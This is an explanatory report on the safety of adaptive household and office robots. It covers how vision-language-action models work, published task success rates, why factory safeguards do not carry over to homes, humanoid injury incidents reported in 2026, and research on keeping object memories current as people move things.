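# Safety of AI robots that adapt to unfamiliar people and moved objects in homes and offices

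## What is an adaptive robot, and what can it do today?

An adaptive robot is one that can do useful work in places and situations its makers did not prepare it for. Most robots today repeat a programmed sequence or move under a person's remote control, as Google DeepMind's head of robotics, Parada (2026), notes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. An adaptive robot takes an instruction in ordinary language, sees the room through cameras and computes its movements as it works. Researchers call it an embodied agent, an AI system that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body.

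Adaptation means acting suitably in a new situation. A robot can do this by generalising from its training, using stored memory or training further. Anyone who has to vouch for the robot needs to know which of these it uses, because only generalising leaves the robot unchanged after it leaves the factory.

Suppose a family unpacks a two-armed robot on wheels and tells it to clear the kitchen. The robot has no record of this kitchen. There are plates on the table, a pan on the stove and a full glass of water near the edge of the counter.

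### From a spoken instruction to a moving arm

The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence published a robot model named π0.7 in April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe the model in enough detail to follow the instruction from start to finish. The model receives up to four camera pictures at a time: one from the front, one from each wrist and, on mobile robots, one from the rear. It also receives up to six earlier frames per camera, taken one second apart, and the positions of the robot's joints. If the glass of water is missing from all of those pictures, no later step can take account of it.

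An order like "clear the kitchen" is too general for a robot arm to follow directly, so software called a planner chooses each step and passes it to the software that moves the body. The planner is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video with text and answers in text. For this order, it might output "pick up the plate" and, some seconds later, "put the plate in the sink". Google's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is a VLM. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), it uses live video to track a task's progress and can have the robot retry a failed step. Many humanoid robots use one model for planning and another for movement (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots*, 2026).

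Very little information may pass between the two models. In an earlier version of Google DeepMind's pair, the planner gave the other model a natural-language instruction for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025). If the planner identifies the glass as full, the instruction has to include that fact, or the arm will move without taking it into account.

The sentence goes to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The VLA supplies the policy, the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to its next movement. π0.7 has about five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. About four billion of them took their starting values from Google's Gemma 3, a general-purpose VLM, and another 860 million form a smaller network that produces the movements.

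That smaller network predicts 50 small movements at a time. Most of the company's robots execute 50 movements per second, so each prediction covers one second. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the movements before it switches to a newer prediction, so for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds the arm follows a prediction based on older pictures. If a child reaches for the same plate during that time, the policy cannot respond until the next prediction arrives.

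π0.7 can also work from a picture of the goal. A separate image generator, which Ai and colleagues call a world model, draws what the cameras should show once the step is complete. It draws a new picture whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. The picture settles details that words leave open, such as how the gripper should hold a fridge handle.

The motor controller sits below the policy. It receives a target position for each joint and drives the motor based on how far the joint is from its target and how fast that distance is changing. This calculation uses no information about plates or people.

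The last part is the guard, a separate program that watches the robot and can warn, block an action or stop it. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself, recommends several layers of protection: a reasoning model to check whether an action makes sense, low-level controllers to avoid collisions and control force, and safety mechanisms in the hardware. Google's planner, ER 2, can also do some of this work. Hansen and Xu report that in the company's tests it halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. This is useful, but a stop that depends on the planner fails whenever the planner misses the person, so a guard in the strict sense has to be separate.

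### What changes in the robot when it adapts

The kinds of adaptation are easier to tell apart in the notation of Ai and colleagues, who write the policy as a probability, π<sub>θ</sub>(a | o, C). The symbol *a* is the robot's next sequence of movements, *o* is what it has recently sensed, and *C* is the prompt, which holds the instruction, the current step and any goal picture. The policy's parameters are θ. Training adjusts θ to make the movements in the recorded data as probable as possible, by approximately maximising the average of log π<sub>θ</sub>(a | o, C).

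When a robot generalises, θ stays the same and only the input is new. The robot receives pictures of the family's kitchen that were not in its training data, and the result depends on how similar they are to the pictures that were. Engineers call a difference between the two a distribution shift. Neither the maker nor the owner has to start generalising or want it to happen. It happens after sale every time somebody buys a new kettle or moves the bin.

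Memory also leaves θ unchanged. The robot stores something about a place or a person, such as which cupboard the glasses belong in, and feeds it back in through *o* or *C*. An object memory, for example, records which objects the robot saw, where and when. In 2024, Google DeepMind's researchers tried something similar with the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, filming a tour of a home or office and giving the robot the video as its knowledge of the place. The robot succeeded on 90% of more than 50 instructions in an area of over 9,000 square feet, according to The Verge Today's *Google deepmind gemini 1 5 pro robot navigation*. When a person showed it a phone, for example, it could lead them to a power outlet. π0.7 uses a much shorter record, a handful of frames from the last few seconds, although its planner also receives the list of steps so far. A robot can only build up memory of a particular home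 after it is sold, because its manufacturer hasn't seen that home.

Retraining changes θ itself. Developers gather new examples, run the training again and install the result. Google DeepMind tested this with Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 on two robot bodies that were not in the model's main training. As the hours of data per task increased, the success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6% on a Dexmate robot and from 6.7% to 53.3% on an SO101. The previous version of the model ended at 33.3% and 6.7%, respectively. Parada says retraining usually takes fewer than 200 examples and a few hours. These results are evidence that retraining has become quick, but the trials involved new bodies and were run by developers, so they don't show that a robot can safely retrain itself in a home. A maker can also send a retrained model to robots it has already sold, and a family's robot may then behave differently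 from when they bought it.

### An air fryer, with and without a coach

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes combining several of these methods to use an air fryer. The company had collected no demonstrations of a robot cooking with one. When told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, a robot running π0.7 made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the task one step at a time. After several such sessions, the developers used the spoken steps to retrain the planner, which then issued the steps itself.

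Coaching changes *C* only while the person is speaking. The later retraining changes the planner's parameters but not the model that moves the arms. Ai and colleagues repeated the procedure on five unfamiliar tasks, and the robot working alone performed roughly as well as it had under live coaching. Nobody had to record new arm movements. This is an attractive way to teach a household robot, though the planner would presumably learn careless sequences from a coach just as readily as careful ones.

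Ai and colleagues report that π0.7's success rates often exceed 90% on tasks from its training data and range from 60 to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of a task with a robot. For example, it succeeded 80% of the time at folding shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry data. Ten experienced human operators, who steered the same arms remotely and had never folded shirts with them, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

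The trials that most resembled the family's kitchen took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms in held-out homes, which are used only for testing and supply no training data. The testers ran 14 scenarios, each a sequence of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying objects or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed clearly more of the instructions than π0.6 or π0.5, the 2025 model that the company had also tried in new homes.

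Another set of trials tested whether a robot would follow unusual requests. In the company's table-clearing data, rubbish always went into the trash and dishes into the dish bin. A model trained on such data can carry out the usual routine instead of the instruction. When the testers asked for the reverse, earlier models struggled and π0.7 did much better. To move food from the microwave to the fridge, against the direction in the data, π0.7 needed the goal picture. A robot would need the same ability to obey an owner who tells it to leave the pan alone today because the oil is still hot.

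It is unclear how unfamiliar the air fryer was. After a long search, the company's staff found two episodes in their data in which a robot closes an air fryer, plus related recordings in DROID, a public collection of robot data. Ai and colleagues concede that with this much data they cannot say definitively which tasks are unseen. The 60 to 80% figure may therefore be somewhat high for a home with very unusual equipment, and it comes from the company that built the model.

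### Success rates by task

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, its own VLA, in July 2026 and published charts of its success rates on individual tasks. Two trade press articles, Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* and Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, give the numbers in text. Apollo is a humanoid from Apptronik, here fitted with two different makes of hand. The Franka Duo is a pair of arms with simple two-fingered grippers.

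| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
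| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | Precision insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | Put together sets of tools | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The plain grippers did better than the five-fingered hands on most of this list, but the tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. Several of the weak results are on kitchen tasks. A humanoid that fails more than half the time to pick something up from the floor will often be unable to retrieve what it drops. The five SharpaWave figures are all multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts per task. If so, a rate of 40% could easily be off by almost 20 percentage points in either direction.

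To clear a kitchen, a robot also has to succeed many times in a row. If it has a 76.3% chance with each of ten objects on a shelf, and one failure does not make another more likely, it will get all ten on the first attempt about 7% of the time. Second attempts can make up for many of these failures, provided the planner detects that the first attempt failed. Hansen and Xu had ER 2 sort video frames into five bands of progress, from just begun to nearly done, and it chose the right band 57.4% of the time. It correctly found the moment when a key event occurred in 91.3% of cases, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size matters in their example, which is deciding when to stop pouring coffee.

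Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* is now the company's most advanced VLA. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, Google reports success rates 30 to 100% higher than the previous version's in laboratory tests, and a 96% success rate for Apollo 2 robots assembling car components in Mercedes-Benz factories. If the laboratory gains are relative, a task that succeeded 36% of the time would now succeed between 47% and 72% of the time. However, the range is an overall one, so it is unclear which of the household tasks above improved, or by how much. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult even in the factory, where the work is repetitive.

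### Which home robots have reached customers

The best-known candidate for the family's kitchen is NEO, a humanoid from the US company 1X. In *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, Merritt (2026) describes it as five feet six inches tall, soft-bodied and slow-moving, with a battery that lasts four hours. 1X's product page lists it at $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or $499 a month with later delivery.

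1X opened orders in October 2025 and says it sold out its first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. In April 2026 it announced full-scale production at a factory in Hayward, California (1X, 2026). Those robots were going to the company's laboratory and to what it calls internal home testing, and it planned to ship the first robots to customers later in the year. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the target for private customers. *1X NEO Review (2026)*, a personal blog post dated 9 October 2026 (Mchunu, 2026), still described NEO as a robot to pre-order. None of these sources confirms that a paying household has received one.

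It is also uncertain what a NEO could do on arrival. 1X claims that the robot has begun to learn on its own and can act in countless scenarios, but journalists have been more reserved. Merritt's headline says that it still needs help, which 1X plans to provide partly through remote human operators. New hands with touch sensing and force control followed in the summer, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judges that the robot needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* leaves open whether any general-purpose home robot can handle the variety of a private home well enough to justify the price.

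The models with the published success rates are further from being sold to consumers than NEO. Google DeepMind supplies Gemini Robotics 2 to early-access partners and the On-Device version to selected testers, and Physical Intelligence invites companies to work with it on applications. The exception is the planner, ER 2, which Google has opened to developers in general. They can connect it to any robot with a suitable interface, including robots Google has never tested.

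## Why is a home or office harder to make safe than a factory?

According to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, Google DeepMind has tried out its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model in Mercedes-Benz factories and has also trained it to notice people, babies and pets, because it expects robots to move into everyday places. The same software may therefore end up in factories, homes and offices, but much of what protects a factory worker is part of the factory rather than the software.

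### How a factory keeps people safe

An engineer who installs a robot arm in a factory usually starts from a task that will hardly change, such as moving a part from a tray to a fixture thousands of times a day. Because the task stays the same, so does the space the arm sweeps through, and the engineer can draw that space on a floor plan. The engineer then goes through the work step by step, including cleaning and repairs, and lists what could hurt someone, such as a hand getting caught between the arm and the fixture or a part flying out of the gripper.

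For each hazard, the engineer estimates how bad the injury would be, how often anyone is exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The engineer removes some hazards by changing the design. For others, the engineer adds safeguards, typically a fence whose gate stops the robot when it opens, or a laser scanner that stops the robot when someone steps too close. Workers are then trained to deal with the remaining hazards.

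International standards describe much of this. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) names two that influenced its safety tests for AI models: ISO 10218-1, on the physical hazards of industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, on limiting the power and force of robots that work beside people.

A home is harder to make safe than a factory because factory safety methods depend on conditions that a home doesn't meet and an office meets only in part. Factories can still be dangerous. In the early 1980s, a Michigan jury awarded $10 million over the death of a worker in a car plant where a robotic system had malfunctioned, according to Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026). A big industrial arm can also do far more damage than a light, slow household robot.

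| What the factory method relies on | In a home | In an office |
|---|---|---|
| A task known in advance | Fails: the owner can ask for anything | Partly holds: the employer can limit the robot to a few jobs, such as deliveries |
| A mapped workspace | Fails: toys, chairs and pans move every day | Partly holds: walls and desks stay put, but bags, chairs and cables don't |
| Trained people | Fails: children, guests and pets come close | Holds for staff, fails for visitors and couriers |
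| A fence, or a sensor that stops the robot when someone enters | Fails for most chores, because people live in the workspace | Holds in a storeroom or at night, fails in a busy corridor |
| A hazard list finished before work starts | Fails: nobody surveys the home | Partly holds: someone can survey the building and keep the list current |

An office is easier to make safe than a home, mainly because it has an employer who can train staff, close a corridor and keep a record of accidents. In a home, a tired parent may have to operate the robot and manage its safety while also standing in its path.

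In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the company iMerit similarly describes the home as a place with children, pets, clutter, people who move unpredictably, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass also argues that makers of humanoids are about a decade behind makers of self-driving cars in collecting and learning from failures. iMerit sells training data, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but his description of the home is hard to dispute.

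### Tasks and hazards that nobody listed

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has no complete list of tasks. The list of possible hazards is even longer, because many things are dangerous only in combination. For example, a cup of water and a laptop are harmless separately, but a cup of water balanced above a laptop is a contextual hazard, which means the danger comes from the situation rather than from either object alone.

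A kitchen with 200 movable objects contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Nearly all of these are harmless, and a general rule such as "keep liquids away from electronics" covers many of the rest. But no engineer could check them one at a time, and the list would be out of date as soon as someone brought home something new.

The danger also depends on who is in the room. Jindal and colleagues point out that a robot can hand a hot cup of coffee to an adult but should not hand one to a child. One of their test cases comes from a real injury report about a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The bedside table may be the best place for that case most of the week, but when the grandchild visits, a robot that returns it there could put it within his reach. Jindal and colleagues describe a "long tail" of such situations, each unlikely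 but some deadly, which routine precautions like smoke alarms do not cover.

A maker could respond by allowing only a short list of tasks, as a factory does. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* expects the first robots to do mainly low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home. That would remove many hazards, but also some of the adaptability that customers are paying for. The maker would also have to tell buyers the conditions under which it validated the robot, which engineers call the operational design domain. Legal 500 warns that these are hard to state plainly. Even a family that understands "not for use near hot liquids when children are present" might break the rule every school morning.

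### People within reach

Factory workers learn where the robot's arm swings and when to stay behind the gate, but a five-year-old at home has had no such training, and a guest may not know the house has a robot.

Some household jobs also require the robot to come close to a person. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where humanoids make beds, fetch water for pills and hand cups of coffee to frail residents. A fence would make that work impossible, so protection has to come from limits on how close the robot comes, how fast it moves and how much force it uses. A push that a healthy adult would barely notice could knock a frail person over. The robot could also injure someone without touching them. One resident in the story asks for a "nice and toasty" bath, and water that is too hot could scald them.

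A robot can also harm people by frightening them, which a limit on force would not prevent. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* reports that police in Macau detained a Unitree robot after it scared an elderly woman so badly that she needed hospital treatment.

Physical harm is also often impossible to undo. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts robots with chatbots: a filter can hold back a harmful paragraph before anyone reads it, but a robot can't take back boiling water it has poured. The paper adds that a safety check can be right but come too late. In the 0.3 to 0.5 seconds between π0.7's predictions, a hand moving at one metre per second would travel 30 to 50 centimetres, enough to cross much of a kitchen counter.

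Li and colleagues also warn that errors compound over a long task. Suppose the family's robot treats a hot pan as a cold one. It might then stack the pan on a plastic chopping board and put the board in a cupboard, steps that would be correct if the pan were cold. On a production line, an inspection between stations can catch an error like this, but a home has no such check unless someone happens to be watching.

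### Why stopping is not always safe

In a factory, a robot's last-resort safety measure is to stop, either by cutting the power at once or by letting the motors bring it to rest first. This works well for an arm bolted to the floor, because brakes can lock its joints when the power goes off. For a robot in a home, both ways of stopping may be unsafe.

A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep correcting its balance, so it falls if the power goes off while it is standing. The Unitree G1, a humanoid common at shows, is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, according to Particle.news' *Boy Struck by Dancing Humanoid in China Video Prompts Safety Questions*. It would fall roughly like a rigid pole of length L and mass m tipping over about its foot. As the pole falls, it converts potential energy, mgL/2, into rotational energy, ½(mL²/3)ω², where g is the acceleration due to gravity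 and ω is the speed of rotation. Its top therefore hits the floor at √(3gL), or about 6.2 metres per second (22 km/h) for a 1.3-metre pole. A real robot's knees would probably fold and soften the fall, but the robot could still land on a toddler playing on the floor.

Leaving the power on also has risks. At a school sports day in Xinjiang in May, a robot tripped and fell but continued its routine and began throwing kung-fu kicks at the performers around it, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*.

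Agility Robotics has built a humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. Kneeling leaves the robot less far to fall and may make it stable enough to switch off, although Tangermann (2026) treats the movement as cowering in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. To kneel, the robot needs working motors, a moment's warning and clear floor. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work on physical safety emphasises control methods that can cope with falls and hardware failures. A maker can also avoid much of the risk of falling by leaving out the legs, as the Brooklyn company Reflex did with its two-metre robot, which stands on a wheeled pedestal.

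Even a robot on wheels can be dangerous because of what it is holding. For example, a family's robot might be carrying a pan of hot oil away from the stove when a child runs in. If the robot freezes, the pan stays above the child. If it loses power, its arm may sag or its grip may loosen, spilling the oil. Kneeling would bring the pan down to the child's height. The best response is probably to keep the pan level, back away and set it down on the stove, but the robot would have to locate both the stove and the child correctly, and a perception error may be why it needed to stop.

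Whether a robot can stop safely depends on what it is doing. A robot that stops while helping someone out of a chair leaves them half standing, and one that stops while filling a bath leaves the tap running. A safeguard that can only cut the power will therefore sometimes make things worse.

### What household injury statistics can tell us

Homes are already dangerous without robots. Jindal and colleagues cite an estimate by the US National Safety Council, a non-profit, of 62 million injuries and nearly 250,000 preventable deaths in the United States in 2023, at a total cost of more than a trillion dollars. Typically, over half of the preventable deaths happen at home. The leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning.

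These figures are a useful guide to the hazards a household robot might encounter. Several of the causes involve things it would handle or leave lying about, such as medicines, hot pans and objects on the stairs. But the figures are totals rather than rates, so they partly reflect how much time people spend at home. The Council's poisoning category also includes accidental drug overdoses, many of which have little to do with how tidy a house is.

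The figures also don't measure how often robots hurt people. They are from 2023, before 1X opened orders for its home humanoid. They are not evidence that home robots are dangerous, or that a robot would prevent some share of these deaths. A robot might prevent a fall by picking toys up off the stairs, or cause one by parking itself on the landing.

### The humanoid injuries reported in 2026

The best-known case happened on 1 June 2026 at an amusement park in Urumqi, China, where a humanoid robot was performing martial-arts moves with children and adults standing around it. Video described in East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) shows the robot throwing a few punches, turning in a circle and kicking a nearby boy, who clutched himself and doubled over. His parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show*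 (2026), although he had no serious injuries.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the machine was probably a Unitree G1, there were no clear barriers, and nobody has established the exact cause of the kick. Many people online took this for a robot attacking a child. However, the entry lists remote-operation systems among the technologies allegedly involved, so a person may well have been steering the robot, though this remains unconfirmed.

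The evidence of remote control is firmer in an earlier case, which reached the national news in August. On 12 November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum told reporters that a staff member was controlling the robot with a remote and misjudged the safe distance (City News Service, *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*). The robot was still in a test rehearsal and the show had not officially opened, according to *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (羊城晚报 [Yangcheng Evening News], 2026).

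The two cases show that a fairly small humanoid can injure a child with one ordinary movement, and that spectators will come within range if nothing keeps them back. They are not evidence about how well an adaptive robot notices children, because the reports do not show that either robot was choosing its movements in response to the people around it. Particle.news reports that in March a dancing robot in Shaanxi struck a boy in the face even though it was performing inside a roped-off ring, because the routine brought it within arm's length of the crowd.

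These were also the easier cases to prevent. An organiser can rehearse a fixed dance, measure how far the robot's legs reach and put the rope further out. An adaptive robot has no fixed routine to measure, and a kitchen has no room for a rope. But an adaptive robot could in principle see the child and stop the kick.

In *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, an amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek, 2026) that anyone who can afford a robot can start a business with it, and that the remote is very easy to learn. His park assigns an operator and a safety attendant to every robot show and clears the crowd before any large movement, but he said that the industry has no common standard and that such precautions are voluntary.

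Most of these reports come from shows because the public mostly meets China's humanoids when they are dancing or fighting. Investment in these robots is running ahead of their ability to do anything outside choreographed demonstrations, according to Reuters' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*.

### How little injury data there is

Even basic facts about the incidents are uncertain. In February, a robot and an elderly spectator collided at a shopping mall in Chengdu. China Newsweek reported that the robot left its planned path and knocked the person down. Witnesses quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said the spectator ran into the robot while trying to avoid it. An engineer would draw different lessons from the two versions.

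Incident databases rely heavily on news reports like these and can add mistakes. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, attributes the Xiangyang injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although the museum said that an employee was operating it. The entry's text is labeled as AI-generated. Anyone who counted such entries to measure the risk of autonomous robots would also count some human errors.

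Reports can also arrive late or not at all. The Xiangyang case took more than nine months to become widely known, even though it involved a kindergarten class, a public museum and a child with missing teeth. A bruise in a private home would be much less likely to make the news.

An injury rate also requires a measure of use, such as the hours robots spend near people. The closest available figure is for sales. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026), but that figure isn't broken down by how many were in laboratories, on stage or in storage. Few AI-controlled robots do chores in homes, and there appears to be no public count of the injuries they cause or their hours of use. The absence of reported injuries in homes is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

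Insurers have started to cover household robots anyway. Blu Radio's *Lanzan seguro para robots domésticos que cubre daños en casa* describes what Tokio Marine HCC International and the broker Adrian Flux call the first British policy for household humanoids, announced on 29 October 2026. The policy covers a robot that falls onto the television, starts a fire or injures a visitor, and it can pay for someone to recover or deactivate a robot that has suddenly failed. Adrian Flux prices each policy individually and plans to revise the terms as new risks become known.

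## What goes wrong when objects are not where they were?

A factory engineer can map a robot's workspace once, but a household robot has to make its own map and update it as the family moves things. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated homes with two or three residents and 76 to 104 objects. The residents moved objects 106 to 213 times a day, so a map made at breakfast would be wrong in many places by lunch.

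A robot can go wrong here in four ways. Its record of an object may be out of date, it may never have seen the object, it may confuse two similar objects, or its arm may reach for the spot where the object stood during training.

### How a robot remembers where things are

Most early systems for finding and fetching objects were designed as if nothing moved. *DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first object memories that both adds and deletes entries as a room changes.

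The robot's camera records colour and distance. Software identifies the objects in each picture and gives each one a feature vector, a list of numbers computed by a VLM so that a picture of a mug and the word "mug" get similar lists. It uses the distance reading and the robot's position to locate each object in the room. DynaMem divides the room into small cubes. For each occupied cube, it stores the feature vector, the number of sightings, the latest picture and the time of that picture.

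When someone asks for a red cup, the system converts the words into a feature vector and finds the cube that matches it best. It then runs a separate object detector on the latest picture of that cube. If the detector finds no red cup, the system returns "object not found". Several earlier systems always returned the best match, so they could send the robot to a blue cup when there was no red one.

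DynaMem deletes old entries that the camera can now see through. If a stored cube lies between the camera and the surface it now measures, the cube must be empty, so the system removes it. It does this only within two metres, because distance readings are noisy further away.

Liu and colleagues tested the DynaMem memory in a kitchen, a game room and a meeting room, rearranging each room three times. The robot using DynaMem completed 70% of 30 requests to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, while OK-Robot, which uses a fixed map, completed 30%. OK-Robot failed to find a moved object in 53.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for DynaMem. In two New York apartments, the robot using DynaMem succeeded in 9 of 17 trials. Four of the eight failures were in navigation, and the rest were in gripping or placing the object.

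The researchers also tested the memory without a robot, on recorded scenes, and it answered 70.6% of questions correctly. The score fell to 67.8% without deletion from the map and to 59.2% without the detector's check, so being able to answer "not found" improved accuracy more than deletion did. Five people who answered the same kind of questions averaged 81.9%, so some of the questions were hard even for people.

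### How long an entry stays true

DynaMem deletes an entry only when the camera views the spot again. Until then the entry gets older, and the robot needs to estimate whether it is still correct.

Suppose people move a mug at random, once every four hours on average. The chance that it is still in place *t* hours after the last sighting is exp(−*t*/4), which is about 61% after two hours and 14% after eight. If the robot should set off only when this chance is at least 90%, it can rely on a sighting for about 25 minutes.

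It is hard to know how long an object will stay where the robot last saw it. In *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?*, Bogenberger, Harrison and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort objects into those that usually stay put, such as a coffee table, and those that people move, such as a chair. While both are out of sight, the robot loses confidence in the chair's position faster than in the table's, and it revisits the areas where its map is most likely to be out of date. In three real environments, it detected 95% of changes on average and found requested objects about 14% faster than a robot that only patrolled.

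*Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) compared two ways of setting the rate. One was a hand-written table, which gave a mug one to three days, a chair five to fourteen days and a fridge ten years. The other, called HiPer, estimated the rate from the recorded histories of similar-looking objects. The table's predictions were much worse. The choice of rate greatly affects the prediction. A mug that stays put for two days on average has a 96% chance of being in place after two hours, instead of 61%.

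HiPer also learns how often each object moves. If one mug stays on a shelf for weeks and an identical one moves every second day, it comes to make different predictions for them. Across 120 simulated sequences, it made about half as many confident errors as a method that uses one rate for all objects (801 against 1,558, out of 42,374 predictions). It also predicted best on scans of 47 real environments, though only 23 objects left their places. The single-rate method did better in a third, much smaller set of five real rooms, where people rearranged things between nearly every visit. The researchers supplied the outlines of the objects and tracked them within each visit, which a robot would have to do for itself.

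The same model shows how much one glance is worth. Canh and colleagues set the detector's chance of missing an object that is there at 20%, and its chance of reporting one that isn't at 0.1%. Suppose the robot comes back after two hours, when the mug has a 61% chance of being in place, and the detector doesn't find it. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to

0.61 × 0.2 / (0.61 × 0.2 + 0.39 × 0.999) ≈ 24%.

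A second failed look lowers the chance that the mug is there to about 6%, if the two misses are independent. If the detector finds the mug, the chance rises above 99.9%. Failing to find an object therefore leaves much more doubt than finding it.

The robot eventually has to drop the entry, and HiPer does so when the predicted chance that the object is still there falls below 50%. In validation tests, a threshold of 20% gave a stale-entry rate of 13.7% and a premature-removal rate of 4.5%. When Canh and colleagues raised the threshold until no stale entries were left, the premature-removal rate rose to 95.5%.

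### A mug, a knife and a bag

The consequences of moving an object depend on what it is. If a home robot goes to fetch a mug that has been moved, it wastes a trip and perhaps closes its gripper on nothing.

Suppose the robot saw a knife in the kitchen rack this morning and someone has since left it on the sofa. The outdated entry for the rack is nearly harmless, because a robot sent to fetch the knife would find the rack empty. The danger is at the sofa, where the robot has no record of a knife. It might drop laundry there, and whoever picks up the laundry could be cut.

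If someone leaves a bag on the stairs, nobody may ever ask the robot where it is. The robot still remembers the stairs as clear, and one with legs might plan a route over them while carrying something hot. A parent carrying a full laundry basket could also trip on the bag, and a robot that never looks at the stairs can't warn them.

Object memories like DynaMem are built mainly to find things such as a mug, but safety also requires detecting what is on the stairs now. DynaMem maps obstacles and updates the map as its robot drives, but Liu and colleagues treated everything lower than 20 centimetres as floor to cope with noisy distance readings. A school bag lying flat in a hallway could easily be lower than that, and a knife on the floor certainly would be. This shortcut was reasonable for a research robot that fetches things, but it would be a poor one in a home with a toddler.

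How long the robot relies on a memory entry should also depend on how serious a mistake would be. If an object stays put for an average time *T* and the robot can tolerate a small probability *p* of being wrong, it can rely on the entry for roughly *p* × *T*. For a knife that people move once a day on average, with a tolerance of one in a thousand, the entry expires after about 86 seconds. With anything that dangerous, the robot can use its memory to decide where to look first, but it still has to look.

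A single threshold for deleting entries is therefore a bad idea. A 61% chance that a knife is still on the counter is too low for the robot to reach for it without looking, but far too high to treat the counter as clear. The robot could keep using the entry to avoid the knife long after it has stopped using it to fetch the knife. The robot's planner and controllers then determine how a stored object limits the arm's movement.

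### When the household changes its routine

The exponential formula treats moves as random, but people move things for reasons. In Wang and Srivastava's simulation, one resident falls ill and stays home for ten days, so a glass normally kept in the kitchen is more likely to be on the nightstand. Nobody tells the robot about the illness, and it can look in up to three rooms for each object.

A simple method listed every room where the robot had seen an object and searched the most recent first. Over 2,480 questions in ten households, it chose the right room first 82.1% of the time and found the object within three rooms 95.0% of the time. Two other methods, which had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, rewrite a summary of the home each night, chose the right room first 77.0% and 76.0% of the time. Part of the list's lead over them came from updating after every room instead of once a night. When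 the model was given the raw sightings, it scored 85.2%, which was not reliably better than the list.

Results on some days were worse than these averages. On the first day of the illness, every method's rate of choosing the right room on its first try fell to about a third for the affected objects. This is a bad time for a robot to lose track of things, because someone is in bed during the day and may have medicines and hot drinks beside them.

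In a longer run, the same resident fell ill again 18 days after the first illness began. For objects that changed rooms, the list's accuracy dropped by 31 percentage points, compared with 59 the first time. The accuracy of the two summary methods dropped about as much as before. With only three households, the direction of this difference is more reliable than its size. The summaries suggest why those methods did not improve. A week after the first recovery, the language model's notes placed objects in their sick-day rooms 426 times but never mentioned an illness. When the researchers told one version of the system about the illness, it predicted where objects would go, but in seven of eight runs a later update deleted the mention of the illness.

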